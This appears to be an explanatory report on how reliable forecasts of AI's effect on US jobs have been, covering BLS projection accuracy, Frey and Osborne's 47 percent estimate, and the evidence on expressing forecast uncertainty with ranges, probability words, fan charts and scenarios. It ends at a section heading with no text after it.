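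Policy could matter about as much as the pace of AI. Economists estimated that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower labor force participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points, while their forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress differ by about 2.4 points that year. Even a forecaster who predicted AI progress perfectly could be wrong about participation if Congress passed an unexpected law.

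### Why experts disagree

Cunningham, who has studied forecasts of AI's economic effects, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the variance of the economists' pooled forecasts into four parts. For participation in 2050, the results were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 56.7% |
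| Different expectations of the outcome in the same scenario | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts (first row). Disagreement about AI's effects (second row) contributes almost 200 times as much as disagreement about its pace (fourth row).

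The pace of AI accounts for only a small share of these economists' disagreement (last row), partly because most of them think its effects would be moderate. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. They expect participation in 2050 to be about 4 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, so raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 percent lowers the overall forecast by only about half a point. If someone thought rapid AI would lower participation by 30 points, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by 4 points.

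The finding has two limitations. Economists may have imagined different levels of AI when they read the same scenario, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about economic effects. The second problem is probably small, since the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 under the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points.

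The survey closed in February 2026, before METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Economists might now give rapid progress a much higher probability than 14 percent. But even raising it to 50 percent would lower their forecast of labor force participation in 2050 by only about 1.5 percentage points, unless they also changed their minds about what such AI would do.

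### Comparing the projections

| Projection | What it measures | How AI enters | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US jobs, 2025 to 2035 | Past productivity trends, with adjustments for some occupations | +3.5% | None |
| Metaculus | US employment, 2025 to 2035 | Each forecaster's own expectations | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% (middle half) |
| Ramírez and colleagues | US labor demand over the next decade | An assumed pace of automation | Net gain of about 4 million jobs, with 11 million people changing occupation | 6 to 16 million people changing occupation |
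| Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio | UK jobs directly involving AI, 2024 to 2035 | Patents and job advertisements | From 158,000 to 3.9 million | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, no scenario | US labor force participation | Each economist's own expectations | 61.0% in 2030, 58.3% in 2050 | 56.9% to 65.2% in 2030 (pooled) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI | US labor force participation | Rapid progress assumed by 2030 | 59.1% in 2030, 55.0% in 2050 | 45.5% to 61% in 2050 |

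The projections agree most clearly on which occupations will do better than others. BLS and McKinsey expect healthcare to grow while office support and sales shrink. Metaculus forecasters expect more nurses and fewer sales representatives, and the surveyed economists expect health jobs to do better than clerical ones. Administrative jobs also decline in the British projection. All of these sources therefore support, in some form, the claim that healthcare jobs will grow more than office support jobs by 2035.

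This is weaker evidence than five independent studies would be, because Metaculus forecasters can read BLS projections and much of the expected growth in healthcare comes from the same aging population. But aging is unusually predictable. The people who will be 80 in 2035 are already 71, and many of them will need care whether or not AI advances quickly.

The projections differ more for computer work. BLS projects that computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3 percent, while the median Metaculus forecast is that software developer jobs will fall by 10.4 percent. Both could be right, because the BLS group is broader and includes fast-growing jobs such as data scientist. Still, the two projections would give a student deciding whether to study programming opposite impressions.

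Faster AI progress also has similar effects across the projections that allow its pace to vary. It lowers participation in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, employment in the Metaculus forecasts, and cognitive employment in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In McKinsey's estimate, faster adoption can force more people to change occupation. The BLS framework is the exception, because it assumes full employment.

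Current projections differ on whether total employment will rise or fall by 2035, and the survey does not settle the question because it covered only 2030 and 2050. A straight line between the economists' forecasts for those years gives labor force participation of about 60.3 percent in 2035 and 59.5 percent in 2041 with no scenario assumed, or 58.1 and 56.8 percent under the rapid-AI scenario. The actual path may be far from straight, particularly if AI's effects arrive suddenly.

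With the population growth that BLS assumes, the US labor force would be the same size in 2035 as in 2025 if participation fell to about 59.2 percent. On the interpolated figures, it would grow by about 1.9 percent with no scenario assumed and shrink by about 1.9 percent with rapid AI. Both changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty about participation, which already spans more than eight percentage points in 2030. Higher or lower immigration over a decade could also plausibly add or remove about 3 million workers, which is about 1.9 percent of the labor force.

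## How often have ten-year job projections got the direction right?

Current projections for 2035 agree more on which occupations will do relatively well than on whether total employment will rise or fall. Older ten-year projections can now be compared with what happened, which helps us judge how much to trust each kind of claim. BLS says its projections should capture long-run trends and their direction, and it publishes evaluations of its past projections.

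### Hit rates, base rates and naive models

The simplest score for directional claims is the hit rate, the share that turn out to be correct. A hit rate means little without a base rate, the score that someone who knew nothing about particular occupations could have achieved. In a growing economy, that person could score well by predicting that every occupation will grow. If 90 of 100 occupations grow over a decade, this prediction is right 90 percent of the time, and an expert who is right 85 percent of the time has done worse.

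Predicting that every occupation will grow is still useless for deciding what to study, because it never identifies a declining occupation. A better test is whether a projection beats a naive model that also describes the mix of jobs. BLS compares its projections with a model in which every occupation keeps its starting share of total employment. A model in which each occupation continues to grow or shrink as it did in the previous decade is harder to beat.

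BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that the projected direction was right for 86 percent of occupational groups. But the base rate was high, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew. Predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time. If the 86 percent refers to the same 22 groups, BLS got 19 right, one more than that prediction would have.

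The 86 percent doesn't fit the evaluation's other counts, though. It requires 19 groups right and three wrong, but BLS projected that two groups would decline and four did, which can't produce exactly three errors. If both projected declines happened, BLS missed the other two and got 20 groups right, or 91 percent. If only one happened, BLS made four errors and scored 82 percent, the same as "everything grows." If neither happened, it made six errors and scored 73 percent. The evaluation may have counted a group whose employment barely changed as a decline in one place but not in another. The evidence that BLS beat "everything grows" in that decade is therefore weak.

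### Three decades of BLS projections

The next table combines this evaluation with those for 2012 to 2022 and 2008 to 2018. The three periods overlap, so they are not independent tests.

| | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth or decline projected correctly | 78% | 77% | 86% |
| Average growth, projected | 10.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Average growth, actual | 6.7% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
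| Correct on which would outgrow the economy | 52% | 67% | Not given |
| Error in the mix of detailed occupations, BLS | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Same error, constant shares | 15.8 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Detailed occupations for which BLS was closer | 56% | 58% | 58% |

BLS missed average growth by 2.4 to 6.4 percentage points, once in one direction and twice in the other. It made the 2008 projections during a recession and expected a faster recovery than occurred. In the latest period, actual growth was twice the projected rate, which BLS attributes partly to the recoveries from that recession and from the pandemic. Errors like these affect nearly every occupation at once, so checking hundreds of occupations in one round does not provide hundreds of independent tests. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) points out that averaging many forecasts cancels the shocks of particular years, while each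 BLS round is a single forecast.

The size of growth was hard to project even in broad bands. For 2014 to 2024, BLS expected ten of the 22 groups to grow at about the average rate and six to grow faster, but only one grew at about the average rate and 14 grew faster. Regardless of which groups these were, at most 12 of the 22 can have ended up in the band BLS projected.

The error in the mix of occupations is the sum of the gaps between projected and actual shares of employment, in percentage points. A misplaced worker counts twice, once in the occupation that is too large and once in the one that is too small. An error of 19.6 points therefore means that BLS put about 9.8 percent of workers in the wrong occupation. Assuming constant shares would have misplaced 10.6 percent, so the BLS projection was better by less than one worker in a hundred.

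An occupation's share of employment rises when the occupation grows faster than total employment and falls when it grows more slowly. Where BLS came closer to the actual share than "no change" did in these comparisons, it must have projected a move in the right direction, because a move in the wrong direction would have been further off. So for 2014 to 2024, BLS correctly projected whether an occupation would grow faster or slower than total employment for at least 58 percent of detailed occupations. The true figure could be higher, because BLS could also have got the direction right but overshot by so much that "no change" was closer.

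BLS's own figure for 2008 to 2018 is 52 percent, below the 56 percent minimum that the same reasoning gives. The BLS figure probably covers only the occupations that BLS expected to grow faster than the economy. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* supports this reading. It gives 67 percent for 2012 to 2022, which matches 8 groups out of 12 but no whole number of groups out of 22. By either measure, BLS ranked occupations slightly better than a coin toss would.

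Across the 22 groups, BLS's total error for 2014 to 2024 was 9.6 points, against 11.5 for a forecast of constant shares. Nearly 90 percent of that advantage came from office support, production and healthcare practitioners. The changes in these groups were large and long-running, so someone who simply continued old trends might have got them right too.

### How well BLS ranked occupations

In *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020), Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared BLS's projections for about 100 occupational categories with the actual growth in each one's share of the workforce. Using shares removes errors about the whole economy, so the comparison measures only how well BLS projected which occupations would do better than others. The projections made in 2010 explained 25.6 percent of the variation in growth up to 2019, and those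 made in 2000 explained 16.3 percent of the variation up to 2010.

If growth rates follow a bell curve, projections that explain 25.6 percent of the variation would correctly identify which of two randomly chosen categories will grow more about 67 percent of the time. Projections that explain 16.3 percent would do so about 63 percent of the time.

A projection that one occupation will outgrow another is more reliable when their projected growth rates are far apart. In the 2010s, an occupation at the edge of the top sixth for projected growth would have outgrown one at the edge of the bottom sixth about 80 percent of the time. Likewise, the projected direction of a single trend is reliable if the expected change is large compared with its error.

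Atalay's results also show that BLS projections were right on average but missed most of the variation in growth between occupations. In the 2010s, when BLS projected that one occupation's share would grow by 10 percentage points more than another's, the actual difference was about 11 points on average. In the 2000s it was about 9. The projections therefore didn't systematically exaggerate or understate these differences. But actual growth rates were spread more than twice as widely as projected ones, because occupations also rose and fell for reasons that BLS did not foresee.

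Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three, which is close to the ratio implied by Atalay's results. BLS is often criticized for this, but a sensible forecaster who can predict only part of the change would also understate the total. If BLS had doubled all its projected differences to match the real spread, its errors would have been larger. Someone using the projections should still expect the job market to change more than projected.

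### Some large misses

In 2010 BLS got the direction wrong for telemarketers. It projected that their number would grow by 7 percent over the decade, but according to Atalay, the number fell by almost half.

BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, but Heppner reports that it grew by 553 percent. This counts as a success in a hit rate because the direction was right, even though there were more than five times as many data scientists as projected. The projection would have helped a student who only wanted to know whether the field would grow, but a university that used the number to decide how many places to offer would have offered far too few.

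BLS also expected the number of retail salespeople to stay stable, but it began to fall after 2014. BLS projected that the long decline in the number of secretaries would level off. Heppner recommends that BLS require a strong justification whenever it departs from an established trend. This rule would have helped with secretaries, but it would not help with an occupation whose trend is about to reverse, as happened with bank tellers.

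### Eighty years of career advice against simple trends

A much longer record comes from the *Occupational Outlook*, the career guidance that BLS has published for about 80 years. Many of its early forecasts were in words, for example that employment in a field would grow slowly. In a 2025 study, the economist Maxim Massenkoff used language models to turn these forecasts into numbers and compared them with later employment. *Predicting Job Loss?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the results.

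Occupations that the *Outlook* expected to grow strongly grew significantly more than those it expected to grow slowly or decline. According to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, occupations in the top third for projected growth grew by 57 percent over two decades (about 2.3 percent a year), and those in the bottom third by 12 percent (about 0.6 percent a year). The episode also says that BLS was right about growth or decline about 70 percent of the time, somewhat below the figures in BLS's recent evaluations.

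Even the bottom third grew on average, so for much of this period readers learned little from a projection that an occupation would grow, and the useful information was in how it ranked against other occupations.

But Massenkoff also found that the *Outlook* did only slightly better than a naive forecast based on each occupation's growth over the previous decade. Jobs have usually disappeared over decades, so recent trends have predicted the near future well. The blog post argues that forecasts of job loss from AI are therefore unlikely to do much better than simple extrapolation. That is reasonable, but both methods would become less accurate if AI changed work much faster than earlier technologies did.

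Good reasoning about technology did not always make the projections right. In 1974 the *Outlook* noted that large shopping centers would need fewer deliveries than many small stores, which would hold back demand for truck drivers. In 1963 it expected airline employment to grow more slowly because supersonic planes would let the same number of aircraft and crews carry more passengers. That reasoning was sound, but airlines never adopted supersonic planes on that scale. A 2026 forecast that robots will reduce the number of warehouse workers could be wrong for the same reason, if warehouses adopt fewer robots than it assumes.

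### How 47 percent of jobs came to be "at risk"

The best-known projection of automation and work came from Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine learning researcher at Oxford, rather than from a statistical agency. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization. They wanted to account for advances in machine learning and robotics that they thought existing studies of routine work had missed.

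Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt confident about labeling. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the official description of each one and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labeled 37 occupations 1, for automatable, including cashiers, paralegals, taxi drivers, and accountants and auditors. The 33 they labeled 0 included nurses, lawyers, plumbers, and waiters and waitresses.

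To extend these labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne identified three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work they thought would be hard for computers for a decade or two. These were perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They represented these bottlenecks with nine ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, from O\*NET, a US government database about occupations. They thought computers could already do almost any other task, given enough data to learn from. Erdil instead attributes to them the narrower view that computers can only follow rules written by a programmer.

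They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples. It gives an occupation the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

where f is a score that depends on the nine ratings. In ordinary logistic regression, f is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne used a more flexible method called a Gaussian process, which lets the effect of one rating depend on the others. For example, originality might matter only in occupations that need little manual work.

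To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labeled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random divisions. Given one test occupation labeled automatable and one labeled non-automatable, the classifier assigned the automatable one the higher probability about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for logistic regression. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct, because the classifier was learning to reproduce the researchers' own judgments.

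Frey and Osborne calculated the probability of computerization for 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of US employment, and called those at 0.7 or above high-risk. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of the workers, medium-risk occupations 19 percent, and low-risk occupations 33 percent.

### What Frey and Osborne claimed, and how people read it

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition" of the labor market. They considered only the jobs that computers could replace and left out any that technology might create. On this reading, the 47 percent figure describes what computers could do, which does not by itself imply job losses.

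However, they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and that most workers in transportation and logistics were likely to be replaced in a first wave. Readers who took the number as a forecast of job losses therefore had some support in the text.

American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* describes Frey and Osborne's study as predicting that 47 percent of jobs "could be lost due to automation", and lists *The Washington Post* and *The Economist* among those that covered it. Michael Handel, in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, notes that this and similar claims led to congressional hearings and government reports. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reports that the study had over 4,100 citations by August 2019. Other researchers had applied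 its automation probabilities to jobs in countries including Australia, Japan and South Africa, and the World Bank had applied them to 40 developing countries.

The 47 percent figure depends a lot on the threshold used to define a high-risk occupation. Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, recalculated the share of employees in high-risk occupations using several thresholds. Their figure at 0.7 is slightly above 47 percent because they left out self-employed people.

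| Threshold for "high risk" | Share of employees at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Nothing in the method favors 0.7 over 0.9, so a headline of "31 percent" would have been equally legitimate.

Coelli and Borland also question the labels. The official task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing record-keeping systems, which computers could not fully take over in 2013. AI has since become much better at interpreting documents, so the objection is stronger if the label is meant to describe 2013 than if it is meant to predict 2033. The study's use of dexterity is harder to defend, because Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their estimated probabilities of automation were higher on average for occupations that need more manual dexterity.

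Treating each occupation as a whole causes another problem. Workers with the same job title do different mixtures of tasks, and some of those mixtures are much easier to automate. Coelli and Borland describe a study by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn that used workers' own reports of their tasks and put only 9 percent of US jobs at risk. They warn that this figure is so much lower mainly because the data grouped all workers into 39 broad occupations. The true share of jobs that computers could do might lie anywhere in a wide range, and the method cannot narrow that range much.

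### What happened to the jobs at risk

A method that poorly estimates how many jobs are at risk could still rank occupations well. Atalay found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 18.5 percent of the variation in occupations' growth from 2010 to 2019. The BLS projections explained more, at 25.6 percent, but 18.5 percent is impressive for probabilities based on nine ratings and 70 yes-or-no judgments. An index of how easily employers could move an occupation's work abroad explained only 6.5 percent.

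Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities also contained information that the BLS projections lacked. For example, they gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation when BLS expected modest job growth. Using both the probabilities and the projections, Atalay could explain 33.9 percent of the variation, which is equivalent to ordering two random occupations correctly about 70 percent of the time.

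Coelli and Borland reached a less favorable conclusion with data on 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. The probabilities alone explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in employment growth. Classifying occupations as routine or non-routine and as manual or cognitive explained 8.2 percent. Adding the probabilities to this classification raised the figure to 8.4 percent, and their remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Over that period, employment in routine cognitive occupations, such as clerks and cashiers, grew by about 1 percent, while employment in each of the other three types grew by 11 or 12 percent.

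The gap between 18.5 and 2.4 percent probably has more to do with how broadly the occupations were defined than with the years studied. Atalay used about 100 broad categories and notes that every measure predicts less well for narrower ones, where random changes are larger. Coelli and Borland used narrow occupations and gave more weight to those with more workers. When they extended their period to 2010–2018, close to Atalay's, the probabilities explained even less.

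In both studies, occupations with higher probabilities tended to grow more slowly. The studies differ on whether Frey and Osborne added anything new because Atalay compared the probabilities with the BLS projections, while Coelli and Borland compared them with measures of routine work. The probabilities overlap heavily with those measures. In Atalay's data, their correlation with routineness is 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of Frey and Osborne's predictive success may therefore come from something economists already knew in 2013, that computers replace routine work first.

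The high-risk label was a poor forecast of decline between 2013 and 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent, compared with about 11 percent in other occupations. Personal care aide, a high-risk occupation, was one of the fastest-growing jobs in the country, with employment rising from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

Handel's article for BLS also found little support for a general acceleration of job loss in occupations that writers on automation often cite as vulnerable. It compared their growth from 1999 to 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018 and with BLS projections to 2029. The 2008 to 2018 figures are too early to test the effects of language models. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) again argues against mass job loss, contrasting Frey and Osborne's claim with BLS projections.

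### The Chicago Fed's reassessment

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) extend the comparison to 2024 in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They point out that generative AI and robotics have eased all three bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne relied on. If those bottlenecks no longer protect the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered safe, their ranking could become less accurate over time.

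Broady and colleagues examined 70 occupations and averaged the percentage changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 in each of Frey and Osborne's risk categories.

| Risk of computerization | Occupations | Average change in employment | Number that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did better on average, as the ranking implies. High-risk occupations did slightly better on average than moderate-risk ones only because the number of fashion and other models, whose probability of computerization was 98 percent, grew by 131 percent. Without that occupation, the average for both groups is about −6 percent.

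The ranking did not reliably predict whether an occupation would grow or shrink. Predicting that every high-risk occupation would shrink and every low-risk one would grow would have been right for 29 of the 52 occupations, 21 of them high-risk and 8 low-risk. Predicting that all 52 would shrink would also have been right 29 times. Within the high-risk category, the number of telemarketers fell by another 51 percent, while the number of forklift and industrial tractor operators grew by 28 percent.

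The sample is a poor basis for conclusions about the whole labor market. Broady and colleagues took their occupations from lists of those where Microsoft's Copilot was most and least useful, so jobs in the middle are missing. The averages give a tiny occupation, such as dredge operators, as much weight as customer service representatives. The period also includes the pandemic, which affected employment of dishwashers and hotel porters in ways unrelated to automation.

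The same paper includes an early check on a newer measure of exposure. From 2019 to 2024, total employment grew by 4 percent in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1 percent in those where it was least useful. Using exposure to predict job loss would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. But generative AI was in wide use for only the last two years of that period, and employment in the most exposed group had begun to fall slightly by 2024.

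### Sign, ranking and size in the projections for 2035

Projections have been best at ranking occupations, particularly when the projected difference is large. BLS, the *Outlook*, and Frey and Osborne all identified groups of occupations that later did better or worse than others. But none ranked individual occupations well enough to make choosing between two similar careers much better than guessing. Much of their success came from trends and patterns of routine work that were already visible.

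BLS also got most signs right, but that was easy in growing economies. It will be harder for 2035, because BLS projects total job growth of only 3.5 percent. In the three evaluations, its projections of average growth were off by a mean of about four percentage points. If growth turned out that much higher than projected, the expected declines in sales jobs (1.4 percent) and production jobs (0.4 percent) would become growth, and the expected 4 percent decline in office support would disappear. If growth turned out that much lower, total employment would fall below its 2025 level. Neither error would change how the groups rank by growth if it affected them all equally.

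Projections have been least reliable about the size of changes. Average growth was twice the projection in one decade and a third below it in another, and the projections for telemarketers and data scientists were of little use to anyone who needed actual numbers. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent did not measure future job loss, and a different threshold would have changed it by tens of percentage points.

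This record gives some support to the claim that healthcare will grow more than office support through 2035, but the evidence is much stronger for the office support half of the claim. In all three evaluations, BLS did better on office support than a forecast that held each group's share of employment constant, but worse on healthcare support, one of the groups it most confidently expects to grow. From 2014 to 2024, healthcare support's share of employment changed by only 0.02 percentage points, while office support's fell by about 2 points, continuing its long decline. Healthcare support therefore outgrew office support mainly because office support's share fell.

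## How should a directional projection be worded, drawn and scored?

A well-founded claim that office support jobs will "likely" shrink by 2035 is of little use if one reader takes "likely" to mean a 55 percent chance and another a 95 percent chance. Much of the evidence on how people read such words comes from climate science, because the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines seven of them numerically.

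### How people read "likely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors meant. Some saw only the sentence, and others could also click to see the panel's definitions. The rest saw a numerical range next to each probability phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

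| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range, the typical reader drew no distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Giving readers the definitions helped only a little. Putting the ranges in the text cut the share of estimates outside the panel's limits from 53 to 41 percent.

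The results also suggest that claims are better stated positively. If a forecaster is over 90 percent sure that an occupation will shrink, "very likely to shrink" and "very unlikely to grow" express the same belief. But the typical reader took "very likely" to mean an 86 percent chance and "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance. Part of this difference may arise because some of the test sentences with "very unlikely" contained a second negative.

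*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that found the same pattern outside Illinois, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 percent interpreted the words as the IPCC does, and 40 percent did so when they also saw the numbers. Budescu recommends always printing a range beside the word and moving the official boundaries closer to how people already use the words.

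A vague event is as much of a problem as a vague probability. One of the sentences said that an ocean current was very unlikely to undergo a "large abrupt transition", and Budescu and colleagues point out that readers could disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. "AI will very likely cause major disruption to office work" has the same problem. Replacing "very likely" with a number would not fix it, because nobody could say in 2035 whether the disruption had been major.

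### What a range does to trust

Forecasters and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether it does. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate and read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

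On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two was too small to distinguish from chance. The verbal warning also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, but the range did not.

In another experiment, adding only the word "estimated" made no difference, because readers did not see the number as any less certain. The last experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on British unemployment. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered it less certain than those who saw 3.9 percent alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, they found that ranges slightly reduced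 trust in the numbers, by about a quarter as much as verbal warnings did.

These experiments were about present facts, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes a test in which a representative sample of 1,174 American adults read that the sea would probably rise about 4 feet in the next century. Adding that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But half of the sample also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This eliminated the benefit and left the share with high trust 4.9 points lower than among people who saw only the single figure.

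In one study cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. But *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Fear of losing trust is therefore a poor reason to publish a projection without a range.

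The storm surge result is a bigger problem for projections about AI, because much of what could go wrong with them has no known probability. Leaving that out would protect trust but be less honest. A forecaster can instead name specific events that would overturn the projection, which gives readers something to watch for. It is not yet known whether this reduces trust less than a general warning does.

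### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC rates its confidence in the evidence separately from likelihood, which is the probability of an outcome. Confidence runs from very low to very high and is a judgment about how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. The panel normally states a likelihood only when it has high confidence in the evidence behind it.

A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we can hold that estimate with very high confidence because nothing anyone learns next year will change it. The chance that the United States has fewer jobs in 2035 than in 2025 might also be near 50 percent (58 percent, interpolating from Metaculus forecasts), but confidence in that estimate is low because new information could easily change it. For example, the median Metaculus forecast for construction jobs went from growth to decline within six months.

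A directional projection should state its probability and how strong the evidence for it is. "Healthcare jobs will grow more than office support jobs" is based on a long decline in office support and the ages of people already alive. A forecast of the number of software developers is based on little more than opinion about AI. A forecaster could give both claims the same probability, but a student should expect the second probability to change more before graduation.

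*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the IPCC calculates likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. Dethier concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. A jobs projection would be clearer if it defined probability as the forecaster's own degree of belief, which others can score later.

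### Single lines, fan charts and scenarios

A single line to 2035 is the simplest way to draw a projection, but it makes the direction look certain. A fan chart surrounds the line with shaded bands that widen the further ahead they go, each with a stated chance of containing the outcome. A scenario set shows several lines, each based on different assumptions.

The Bank of England, which had published fan charts in their current form since 1996, reconsidered them after large errors in its inflation forecasts. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them in an April 2024 review. He thought they had "weak conceptual foundations", conveyed little that the bank could not express more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting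 on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

Economists who follow the bank were divided. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection edited by Aikman and Barwell, Charles Goodhart objects that there are so many possible scenarios that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. David Aikman's objection is about accountability. Over many years, one can check whether inflation fell inside each band of a fan chart as often as the chart implied, but it is unclear how anyone would check a set of scenarios. That objection is stronger for AI, since a forecaster who publishes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios without probabilities can hardly be wrong.

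In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of the war in Iran, the bank went further than Bernanke had suggested and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, warns in the speech *Central reservations* that people may wrongly take the middle of three scenarios as the most likely. That would have misled them in this case, because when Taylor reconstructed the usual central forecast, its inflation path lay between the two milder scenarios. The third scenario was extreme, with energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of market expectations.

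The three scenarios also varied both the size of the energy shock and how strongly wages and prices responded to it, so readers could not tell which mattered more. Scenarios for AI and work have the same weakness if the fast scenario combines better AI with quicker adoption and fewer new tasks. Taylor thinks scenarios should supplement a central forecast because they cannot supply a probability distribution. He notes that the uncertainty shown by a fan chart remains even if the chart is removed.

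Experiments give fan charts some support. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) tested fan charts, dot plots, ranges and other formats on experts and the general public. People understood fan charts well, and fan charts best conveyed both the expected outcome and the uncertainty. In a second experiment, with 1,600 people in the United Kingdom, a single number at first brought people's expectations slightly closer to the forecast than a fan chart did. But after the forecast missed, people who had seen the single number lost much more faith in the forecast than those who had seen a fan chart.

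In an earlier laboratory experiment, Rholes and Petersen (2020) found that single-number projections steered participants' expectations better, while adding a probability distribution increased their errors and made the central bank less credible. Steering expectations is part of a central bank's job because expected inflation affects actual inflation. A ten-year jobs projection isn't meant to steer expectations and will almost certainly miss, so the evidence on what happens after a miss is more relevant.

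A fan chart still needs a defensible probability distribution. Modeling Unforeseeable Future's newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch March* argues that fan charts are the wrong format when the economy may be undergoing structural change, because past forecast errors then give little idea of future ones. AI could well bring that kind of change. The newsletter proposes scenarios with a band around each one and "signposts" that show which scenario is unfolding. The Bank for International Settlements' *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* reports that more central banks are combining scenarios with fan charts.

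For a directional projection, the most important addition to either format is a horizontal line at the starting level, so readers can see whether the fan lies on one side of it. On a chart of the Metaculus forecasts, the middle band for registered nurses would be entirely above the line in 2035, while the band for total employment would straddle it. An extreme scenario can go on the same chart as a separate, labeled line with its own probability. The drawing should stop where the data run out, just as METR declines to give exact time horizons above 16 hours.

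### Manski's case against exact numbers

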